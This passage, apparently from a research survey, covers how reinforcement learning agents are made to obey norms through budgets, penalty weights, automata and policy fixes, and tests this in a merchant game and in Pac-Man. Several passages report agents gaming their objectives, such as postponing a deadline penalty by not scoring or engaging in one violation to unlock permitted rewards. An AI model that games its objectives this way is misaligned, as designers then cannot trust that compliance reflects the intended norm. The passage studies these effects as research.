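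Convergence proofs for budgeted learning usually exclude such cases. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume the Slater condition, which is that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) makes the same assumption for a newer algorithm, and also assumes that the designer knows how much room there is. A forced violation breaks the condition. So does any budget of 0, even in a peaceful forest, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

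A program that adjusts multipliers still produces some behaviour. With separate budgets, the multiplier for entries keeps rising, but it lowers the scores of surrendering and fighting equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The multiplier for unrepaired violations settles around 40, and the merchant fights in about a tenth of its games, as the designer wanted. With the pooled budget, the single multiplier rises past 40, after which the merchant always surrenders. The pooled budget therefore enforces the secondary duty only when the merchant cannot stay out.

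This is luck and can't be relied on. If the merchant could lower its entries a little by giving up trade altogether, the rising multiplier would eventually make it do so. Implementations also tend to cap the multiplier, and the behaviour then depends on the cap's value.

Another approach is to rank policies even when all of them fail. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an objective called ConSat that does this. Among policies that miss the threshold, ConSat prefers the one that comes closer, and it compares policies by reward only if they reach the threshold. If the threshold applies only to entries, surrendering and fighting tie because each involves one entry. ConSat favours surrendering only if the designer also includes unrepaired violations in the threshold.

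Engineers often repair infeasible problems with slack variables, which let a program exceed a limit at a price:

maximise reward − K₁z₁ − K₂z₂

subject to primary violations ≤ 0.5 + z₁, unrepaired violations ≤ 0.1 + z₂, and z₁, z₂ ≥ 0

When the road is closed, z₁ rises to 0.5 and the problem has a solution again. As long as K₂ is above 40, the merchant fights in only a tenth of its games. K₁ has to be above 20, because otherwise the merchant would use the slack to make extra entries even when the safe road is open. These are the same minimums as for the penalty weights. A slack variable in effect adds a penalty weight that applies only to violations beyond an allowance, so the designer still has to find the weight.

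The budget could also depend on the situation, with 0 entries allowed while the safe road is open and 1 while it is closed, but then somebody has to know which maps have a safe road. Alternatively, an algorithm can first compute the smallest possible expected number of entries and use that as the budget, which is how planners enforce strict rankings. If the road is closed in 30% of games, the smallest number is 0.3, and the merchant can only meet that budget by staying out whenever the road is open. The estimate has to be accurate, because a budget of 0.29 is impossible to meet and one of 0.35 allows unnecessary entries.

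### Averages and individual games

The coin-tossing merchant meets its budget by behaving perfectly in half of its games and badly in the rest. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that a budget that can be met this way is the wrong target for ethical norms, because a creature harmed in one game is no better off if the agent behaves well in the next.

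They tested explicit norms in Craftax, a survival game where an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. One norm forbade killing passive animals such as cows. Another allowed 8 units of wood per game, with each further unit counting as a violation. Without norms, the agent killed a passive animal in 95% of its games and exceeded the wood limit by about five units.

One group of agents trained with fixed weights, and another with a Lagrange multiplier and a budget on the average number of violations. A third had a budget for each game separately. Its objective for a game with reward R and v violations was roughly

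u = g(v) × R − ρv

where g(v) is close to 1 while v is within the budget and close to 0 beyond it, and ρ is a small charge for each violation. An agent that goes over its budget thus loses nearly all credit for the game. During training it receives the change in u at every step, and it can see its running totals of reward and violations.

For the ban on killing, the researchers compared agents with similar returns:

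| Agent | Average return | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 in each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the two budgeted agents is small, and the agent with the average budget didn't break any rule it had, since its budget doesn't limit violations in any single game. The gap was larger on the wood norm, where the agent with a budget for each game had more than one violation in 10% of games, and the agent with an average budget did in 55%. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one game with three training runs per setting, and one run on the wood task collapsed. Every type of agent lost about 16% of its return when keeping violations near zero, so the stricter objective didn't reduce return any further.

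The agent's view of its running totals does not by itself explain its better behaviour. The researchers gave the same information to an agent with a weighted penalty, and it did no better than other agents with weighted penalties, so the information helps only if the objective uses it.

A limit for each game would also change the three-policy example. With at most one entry and no unrepaired violations per game, the merchant never fights, but it enters and surrenders in every game, for a reward of 80, because the limit allows one entry each time. The limit therefore enforces the secondary duty but not the ban. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses a related design that adds the accumulated costs to the state and penalises exceeding the budget. With an infinite penalty, every possible course of events has to stay within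 the budget, so a single forced violation again leaves no solution.

Memory can also carry over from one game to the next. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues keeps a running total of violations relative to the budget and uses it to compute the penalty for the next violation. The penalty is zero while the total is below the allowance, then grows gradually up to a maximum. With the pooled budget of 0.5 per game, four games without a violation would give the merchant a credit of 2, enough for one fight without a penalty. Few people would accept this for assault, though it is sensible for a limit on electricity use, and Singh and colleagues agree that averages are the right target for limits of that kind.

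A constraint can also apply to probabilities. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, maximise reward subject to a formula of deontic logic, such as a duty to ensure that the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit with probability at least 0.5. An agent that violates a norm ten times per game in 1% of its games has the same expected count, 0.1 violations per game, as one that violates it once per game in 10% of its games. A limit on the probability of any violation distinguishes the two, but it favours the agent that sometimes commits ten violations in a game.

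Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies. The merchant's game is also deterministic, so without a coin toss the merchant enters with probability 0 or 1. A merchant with a 50% limit on the probability of entering would therefore stay out. Their algorithm finds a policy that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall, and it doesn't yet deal with conflicts between norms.

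### What adding up visits can't express

Behind all average budgets is one piece of arithmetic. For each state s and action a, let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes a in s. The expected violation cost is then

V_C = Σ C(s, a) ρ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

A policy's cost is linear in its visit counts, so two policies with the same visit counts have the same cost, and a mixture of two policies has the weighted average of their costs. If two policies meet a budget, every mixture of them meets it too.

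Suppose a designer lists finitely many acceptable and unacceptable policies and may choose any costs and limits. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that some set of budgets separates the two lists exactly when no unacceptable policy's visit counts are a weighted average of the acceptable policies' visit counts. The designer never needs more budgets than there are unacceptable policies.

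Among policies without randomness, limits on discounted counts can always separate the acceptable from the unacceptable, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. In one of Miura's examples, an agent makes two choices between actions 1 and 2, and it should choose a different action each time. No single reward makes both acceptable policies optimal without also making the unacceptable ones optimal. Two limits are enough to separate them, requiring the discounted count of action 2 to be at least 2 and at most 8. These limits exclude the agent that never takes action 2, whose count is 0, and the one that always takes it, whose count is 10.

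Suppose a robot in a corridor passes someone at every step and should always pass on the same side, either left or right. This norm fails Miura's test. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always passes on the left has discounted visit counts of 10 for left and 0 for right, and one that always passes on the right has 0 and 10. A robot that picks a side at random each time breaks the norm repeatedly, and its expected counts are 5 and 5. These are the exact average of the other two robots' counts, so any budget that accepts both of those robots must also accept the random one.

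An automaton solves this problem by recording in the product process which side the robot used last, so switching sides becomes an event with its own violation cost. The two consistent robots then have an expected cost of 0 and the random one an expected cost of 4.5, so a budget of 0 separates them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) traces its negative results to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It leaves rewards based on history for later work and raises the question of whether the state would have to grow with them, as it does in the product process.

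Skalse and Abate prove several limits on what a single reward can express, and automata remove only some of them. One theorem shows that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can make an agent's return a curved function of some other return in every possible course of events. A designer therefore can't make the total penalty grow with the square of the number of violations in the original game. An automaton that counts violations removes the basic obstacle by penalizing the first by 1, the second by 3 and the third by 5, which gives running totals of 1, 4 and 9. The count still needs an upper limit, and discounting makes the totals inexact.

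Thresholds on averages are different. Skalse and Abate show that one Markov reward can reproduce an ordering of policies by several objectives only if that ordering corresponds to a fixed weighting of the objectives. The three-policy example shows why a budget doesn't. Suppose the merchant enters and surrenders with probability p and otherwise stays out, with a budget of 0.5 entries. By the budget, policies get better as p rises to 0.5, and every policy beyond that point is worse than all the ones before it. With a penalty weight w, the score is

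60 + p(20 − w)

which either rises all the way, falls all the way or stays flat. No w makes it rise and then drop. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals that includes constrained decision processes. An automaton that restarts with every game can't help, because the average over many games isn't part of the history of any one of them. The multiplier of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gets round this only because it carries over from game to game.

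How much this matters depends on whether the reward must rank all policies correctly, as the theorem requires, or only make the best one optimal. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. That is why penalty weights could reproduce the merchant's ranked norms, even though a strict ranking also fails the theorem's condition. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement, arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

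The last limit concerns what an agent *could* have done. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, and their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. For any one environment, somebody can write a reward that ranks policies correctly, but except in trivial cases no single reward does so in all environments. "Enter a dangerous area only if there is no safe road" is also a modal norm, and it would have solved the problem of the closed road. An automaton reads labels for what has happened, so it can't tell an avoidable entry from an unavoidable one. It could use a label such as safe_road_open if the game supplied one, but somebody would already have had to work out from the map whether a safe road was open.

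These theorems are part of a debate about Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising one summed reward captures everything people mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the requirements that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the more practical point that many problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

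### Prices, quotas and sanctions

Even where the arithmetic works, one might object that a norm isn't a price. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as what people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as what they suffer for doing something forbidden. Someone who pays a parking fee has done nothing wrong, while someone who pays a parking fine has, even if the amounts are equal. On this view, a penalty weight treats a forbidden act as permitted for a fee, and a budget treats it as permitted up to a limit.

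*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) gives the best-known evidence that people care about the difference between an obligation and a price. Day-care centres in Israel introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A common interpretation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

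This can't happen to an agent that simply maximises penalised reward. Suppose π is the best policy at weight w and π′ the best at a higher weight w′. Since each is at least as good as the other at its own weight,

V_R(π) − wV_C(π) ≥ V_R(π′) − wV_C(π′)

V_R(π′) − w′V_C(π′) ≥ V_R(π) − w′V_C(π)

Adding these gives (w′ − w)(V_C(π) − V_C(π′)) ≥ 0, so the higher weight never leads to more violations. The merchant has no sense of obligation that a fine could displace. The warning from the day-care study therefore applies to people who live with fines, and perhaps to agents that learn from such people, but not to the merchant.

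The conceptual side of the objection is harder to dismiss. A merchant that gains 30 points by entering and loses 25 for the violation has acted optimally under its objective, and the total does not show that entering was wrong. The automaton preserves part of the distinction between a violation and a price. It signals a violation whether or not the agent profited, and that signal can trigger a duty to surrender goods or apologise, while paying an ordinary price triggers no such duty. But the designer must specify this further duty, and pooling the costs can still cancel it.

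A useful agent needs some trade-off between violations and its other goals, but it doesn't follow that a given violation must have the same weight everywhere. Defenders of weights argue that any choice under risk implies a trade-off. For example, an observer can compute the weight a self-driving car gives to a collision from the risks it takes and the ones it refuses. On this view, a budget only hides that weight in the Lagrange multiplier.

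Suppose a driver has a separate speeding budget for each of two villages, and one more minute of speeding is worth 20 points to the driver in the first village and 100 in the second. Moving a minute of speeding from the first to the second would gain 80 points without changing the total time spent speeding. But people in the second village would bear more risk, and safer streets in the first don't make up for it. Someone who thinks each village has its own claim to safety can accept some risk in both while refusing to trade one village's risk for the other's.

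## Tests with deep learning agents in Pac-Man

Most tests of penalty weights used the merchant game, which is deterministic and small enough for a table of Q-values. Pac-Man has randomly moving ghosts and far too many states for a table. In a thesis at TU Wien, Schiehl (2023) trained agents that obeyed their norms and won most of their games in a simplified Pac-Man, but did less well in a more complex version. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) attached normative restraining bolts to neural networks and tested them with six sets of norms.

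### The maze and the norms

The maze is a 5 × 18 grid with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, he loses 500 points and the game ends. A power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The highest possible score is 1,795, which includes 800 for eating both ghosts after each power pellet, so an agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 995.

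| Norm set | Ban on eating ghosts | Permission to eat the blue ghost | Duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | Duty to stop for a turn after eating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | yes | | | |
| Vegetarian | yes | yes | | |
| Hungry | | | yes | |
| HungryVegan | yes | | yes | |
| HungryVegetarian | yes | yes | yes | |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | yes | | yes | yes |

The duty to eat a ghost is an achievement obligation with a deadline in points rather than time. Its violation specification is

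◇(score_0 ∧ (¬eat_ghost U score_100))

Eating a ghost brings 200 points, so it usually takes the score past 100 in the same step. Under a literal reading of the formula, a ghost eaten at the deadline step is too late. The trained agents usually complied, so the software must treat such ties differently.

The network receives 83 features of the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts. It also has one input for each automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. These extra inputs indicate whether the agent still has to eat a ghost. However, the score gives almost the same information, since an agent with fewer than 100 points has almost certainly not eaten one. Pac-Man is therefore a fairly easy test of an automaton's memory.

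The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table, and learns from a random sample of stored past steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, by maximising

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

A estimates how much better an action is than the agent's usual choice, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping removes any incentive to move ρ far from 1 in a single update.

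For each norm set, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalty weights between 50 and 5,000 and scored the results with the softened ranking described earlier. They then trained 20 new agents with the best combination and ran each for 10,000 games. Retraining matters because the best of 100 noisy results is probably partly due to luck.

### Keeping a single ban

The table gives averages per game. "Forbidden ghosts" means orange ghosts where the permission applies and all ghosts otherwise.

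| Norm set | Algorithm | Duty to eat violated | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
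| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

When the only norm was a ban on eating ghosts, DQN ate about one ghost per 110 games and PPO about one per 210. Without norms, they ate almost four per game. The ban lowers the score mostly by removing the points for ghosts. DQN earned 87% of the 995 points available without eating ghosts, compared with 83% of all 1,795 points when it had no norms. It also won more often with the ban, probably because chasing ghosts is risky.

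The search yielded a weight of 1,637 for the ban, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. A weight slightly above 200 would be enough to stop Pac-Man from hunting, but ghosts move at random and Pac-Man can run into a scared one by accident. A larger weight makes it keep a greater distance, which lowers its score somewhat. At 1,637, eating a ghost is worse than losing the game, which means a loss of at most 1,495 points (the 500-point penalty plus the 995 that Pac-Man could still have earned). Both the number of violations and the score level off as the weight rises.

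### A permission that one algorithm barely used

Under the Vegetarian norms, Pac-Man can eat the blue ghost twice per game, once after each power pellet. DQN ate it 1.90 times on average, slightly more than the 1.85 times without norms. PPO ate it 0.73 times, down from 1.82.

PPO committed fewer violations than the other algorithm, 0.024 per game against 0.053, partly because it avoided a ghost that it was allowed to eat. The 1.17 blue ghosts it passed up were worth about 234 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 251-point gap between the two algorithms' scores.

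Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart from the features it received. An agent that is unsure of a ghost's colour has good reason to be cautious. If it believes that a ghost is orange with probability p, and the penalty weight is w, eating the ghost is worth

200 − pw

With a weight of 1,637, as in the Vegan set, this is negative once p exceeds 12%. An agent that is 85% sure the ghost is blue would therefore leave it alone. The permission has a cost of 0, as intended, but the agent benefits only if it can recognise when the permission applies. Raising the weight to prevent more violations makes the agent give up more permitted actions.

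The HungryVegetarian results support this explanation. When PPO also had to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, it ate 1.79 blue ghosts per game, but the number of orange ghosts it ate rose from 0.024 to 0.40. An agent that confuses the ghosts would behave this way when a second norm requires it to eat one. The weights and training times also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

### Conflicting duties

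Under HungryVegan, Pac-Man must eat a ghost before reaching 100 points and must not eat any ghosts. The duty to eat ranks higher, so the right policy is to eat exactly one ghost, in time. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and violating the duty to eat in 4% of games. DQN violated that duty in 41% of games and won only 18% of them.

DQN did worse than its 41% violation rate suggests. An agent violates the duty only when it reaches 100 points without having eaten a ghost, so a game that ends before then doesn't count as a violation. DQN ate a ghost in at most 9% of its games. That leaves about half of its games, in which it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. The published figures imply that DQN fulfilled the duty in about 8% of its games and PPO in about 96%.

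The timing of the penalties may explain this. The penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, while the penalty for not eating one comes when the score reaches 100, usually just after Pac-Man has eaten a food pellet. An agent could easily learn to avoid scoring 100 points instead of learning to eat a ghost. Wandering over empty squares also lowers the score, which postpones the deadline, much as the merchant avoided a penalty by circling near home.

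DQN won 77% of its games under HungryPenaltyVegan, which contains the same conflict and one more duty, so its failure under HungryVegan doesn't show that it can't handle conflicting norms. The researchers searched for both sets of weights using PPO and reused them for DQN, so the HungryVegan weights may have suited DQN poorly.

HungryPenaltyVegan adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. DQN never violated it, and PPO did so 0.003 times per game. Since PPO ate 1.10 ghosts per game, it failed to stop after about one ghost in 340, whereas the agents without norms failed to stop after more than 90% of the ghosts they ate. The secondary duty therefore worked, but it was easy to obey, since stopping loses Pac-Man 1 point and perhaps some safety, while the merchant had to give up its goods.

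In the HungryVegetarian set, the agent can satisfy every norm by eating the blue ghost in time. Neufeld and colleagues rescored their trials with different values of b, which controls how strongly the search favours higher-ranked norms. As b rose, the preferred weights led to slightly fewer violations of the duty to eat but many more violations of the ban on eating orange ghosts. Presumably an agent under pressure to eat quickly eats whichever ghost is closer. They had searched for weights that work well at b = 10, so they may have missed better ones for other values.

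The search also missed better weights at b = 10. With alternative weights, DQN's violations of the duty to eat fell from 0.17 to 0.08 per game, and the number of orange ghosts fell from 0.21 to 0.05. By the study's own formula, the alternative weights score about 103 and the search's weights about 92. With only five agents per trial, chance differences in training can evidently hide an improvement of this size.

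### Learning from images

In another experiment, DQN received pictures of the game instead of the 83 features. The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale, shrank them to a third of their height and width, and gave the network two consecutive frames so it could detect movement. The network still received the automaton states as separate inputs.

| Norm set | Duty to eat violated | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Blue ghosts eaten under the permission | Wins |
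|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 3.65 | – | 84% |
| Vegan | – | 0.0009 | – | 88% |
| Vegetarian | – | 0.10 | 1.58 | 90% |
| Hungry, average | 0.14 | – | – | 65% |
| Hungry, best agent | 0.07 | – | – | 86% |

The ban worked better with images than with features, but the permission worked worse. Neufeld and colleagues point out that scared ghosts turn very pale, which makes their colours hard to distinguish. Converting the images to greyscale probably made this harder, although the agent evidently got some information from brightness, since it ate about sixteen blue ghosts for every orange one.

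Training failed for the three sets that combine the duty to eat with the ban, and the study gives no figures for them. The researchers attribute the failure to the delayed penalty. The agent has to connect a penalty at 100 points with ghosts it left alone many steps earlier, while under the ban it is penalised immediately each time it tries to eat one. When its input is images, it must also learn what a ghost looks like from the same rewards.

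A possible remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which gives small rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. For example, Pac-Man could receive a small reward for approaching a scared ghost while it still had to eat one. Neufeld and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Norms outside the reward

Other researchers have kept the norms out of the agent's reward and corrected its actions while it plays. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, call such corrections "policy fixes". They use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. At each step:

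1. The solver considers plans for the next k moves, using a model of the maze near Pac-Man.
2. For each plan, it checks every way the ghosts could move and finds the largest total penalty for violations.
3. It picks a plan that keeps this worst case low while staying close to what the trained agent prefers.
4. Pac-Man makes the first move of the plan, and the process starts again.

A restraining bolt reduces the *expected* number of violations, so a rare accident matters less than a likely one. A policy fix guards against the worst case within its horizon, however improbable. It needs no retraining when the norms change, but someone has to write a model of the game.

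Pac-Man broke the vegan norm less often and won more games when the method planned further ahead. In a 28 × 27 maze with four ghosts, it ate 2.28 ghosts per game without norms. With the vegan norm and a horizon of one move, it ate 0.09 and won 78% of its games. With a horizon of six moves, it ate 0.03 and won 88%. Adam and Eiter note that their method with a one-move horizon amounts to the normative supervisor, so the difference roughly measures how much planning improves on the supervisor. The fixes also let Pac-Man use its permissions. In a 20 × 11 maze where it was permitted to eat only the blue ghost, it ate no orange ghosts and between 0.77 and 0.84 blue ghosts per game, compared with 0.83 blue ghosts without norms. Each fix took at most 54 milliseconds on average.

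Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, built policy fixes into a deep learning agent. Neufeld and colleagues compare their bolts with this method and with the original fixes, using the figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published:

| Method | Vegan: forbidden ghosts | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: forbidden ghosts | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
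| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

This comparison uses the same two norm sets and apparently the same small maze, since Neufeld and colleagues mention a larger maze only when describing older work. The bolts were clearly better on the simple ban. With the permission, no method was best on both violations and score. OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO. The bolts also trained on more games, though the planning methods needed more computation for each step. Neither planning method was tested on deadlines or secondary duties, so the results don't show which approach handles those best.

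The older results come from a 20 × 11 maze with 97 food pellets. In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) used a system that inferred the ban from demonstrations instead of being given it explicitly. The system trained one policy to follow the ban and another to score points. The preprint, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), explains that a third component chose between the policies at each step, based on the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Pac-Man ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game, but over only 100 games, or about three ghosts in total.

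In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative supervisor in the same maze across 1,000 games. Pac-Man ate 0.02 ghosts per game with a policy that already avoided ghosts and 0.043 with one that hunted them. These results concern the same ban as those of Noothigattu and colleagues. The 2022 vegetarian results aren't comparable with the later ones, because the blue ghost was the forbidden one in 2022.

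Comparing numbers between mazes is risky. Policy fixes led to about 0.02 forbidden ghosts per game in Adam and Eiter's 20 × 11 maze and 0.19 in the small maze, a tenfold difference that is larger than most of the differences between methods. Avoiding ghosts is easier in a larger maze, so the bolts' lower figures in the small maze are encouraging, but only a test in the same maze could show whether the bolts perform better.

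The supervisor experiments also show how a permission can encourage violations. In one version, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely after its first violation. It violated the ban 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. With the ordinary ban and the same type of policy, it ate 43 ghosts, each a violation. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to get into situations where a first violation was unavoidable because it could then score points by eating permitted ghosts. The rise from 43 violations to 55 is small enough to be chance, but the permission creates an incentive to violate the ban, since the agent can then collect rewards that it couldn't otherwise.

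Correcting an agent's actions from outside can also stop it from doing its job. When the supervisor forbade Pac-Man to eat power pellets, its win rate fell from about 91% to 14%. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) reports a similar effect with a simulated taxi that must seek safety during hurricanes. When the taxi's actions were filtered, violations of its duty to be somewhere safe fell from 10.0 to 8.0 per run, but the share of passengers it delivered fell from 98% to 55%. Part of that loss is unavoidable under the norms, because a taxi can't deliver anyone while sheltering from a hurricane.

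Apart from the work of Noothigattu and colleagues, all these Pac-Man studies come from researchers at TU Wien and their co-authors. One Viennese research project helped fund the policy fixes, OFTEN-DEEPRL and the 2026 bolts, and Tappler co-wrote the last two. The code for the 2026 study is public, but no independent group has repeated the comparison yet. Each of the six norm sets also has at most three norms, while a self-driving car would need many more.

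### When the labels are wrong

All six norm sets rely on labels that are always correct. The game's software tracks when Pac-Man eats a ghost and what colour the ghost is, even when the agent receives only a greyscale image. A robot would have to detect such events with cameras and other sensors. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors could lead to missed or undeserved penalties, slower learning and worse policies, but they didn't test this.

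Missed violations are easier to correct for than false alarms. If the detector misses half of all violations at random, a penalty weight of 1,637 works like one of about 820, and doubling the weight makes up for it. But if the detector mistakes one blue ghost in eight for an orange one, the expected penalty for eating a blue ghost at a weight of 1,637 exceeds the reward, even for an agent that can tell the ghosts apart perfectly. Raising the weight to compensate for missed violations would make this worse.

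Detection errors have longer-lasting effects when a duty has a deadline than under a simple ban, where an error affects only the step in which it occurs. If the detector misses the moment when Pac-Man eats a ghost, the automaton still treats the duty as unfulfilled and applies a penalty at 100 points. If the detector wrongly reports that a ghost was eaten, the automaton cancels the duty.

Researchers have studied this problem for reward machines, which are automata that reward an agent for sequences of events. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the assumption of perfect labels unrealistic and presents a way to learn the automaton from unreliable ones. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the true labels as hidden, so the agent has to estimate them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*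 (2026) defines rewards over beliefs about the automaton's state. An agent that is 70% sure it has eaten a ghost could then act on that probability instead of treating the duty as either fulfilled or unfulfilled. A designer would still have to decide whether a 30% chance of a violation should incur 30% of the penalty.
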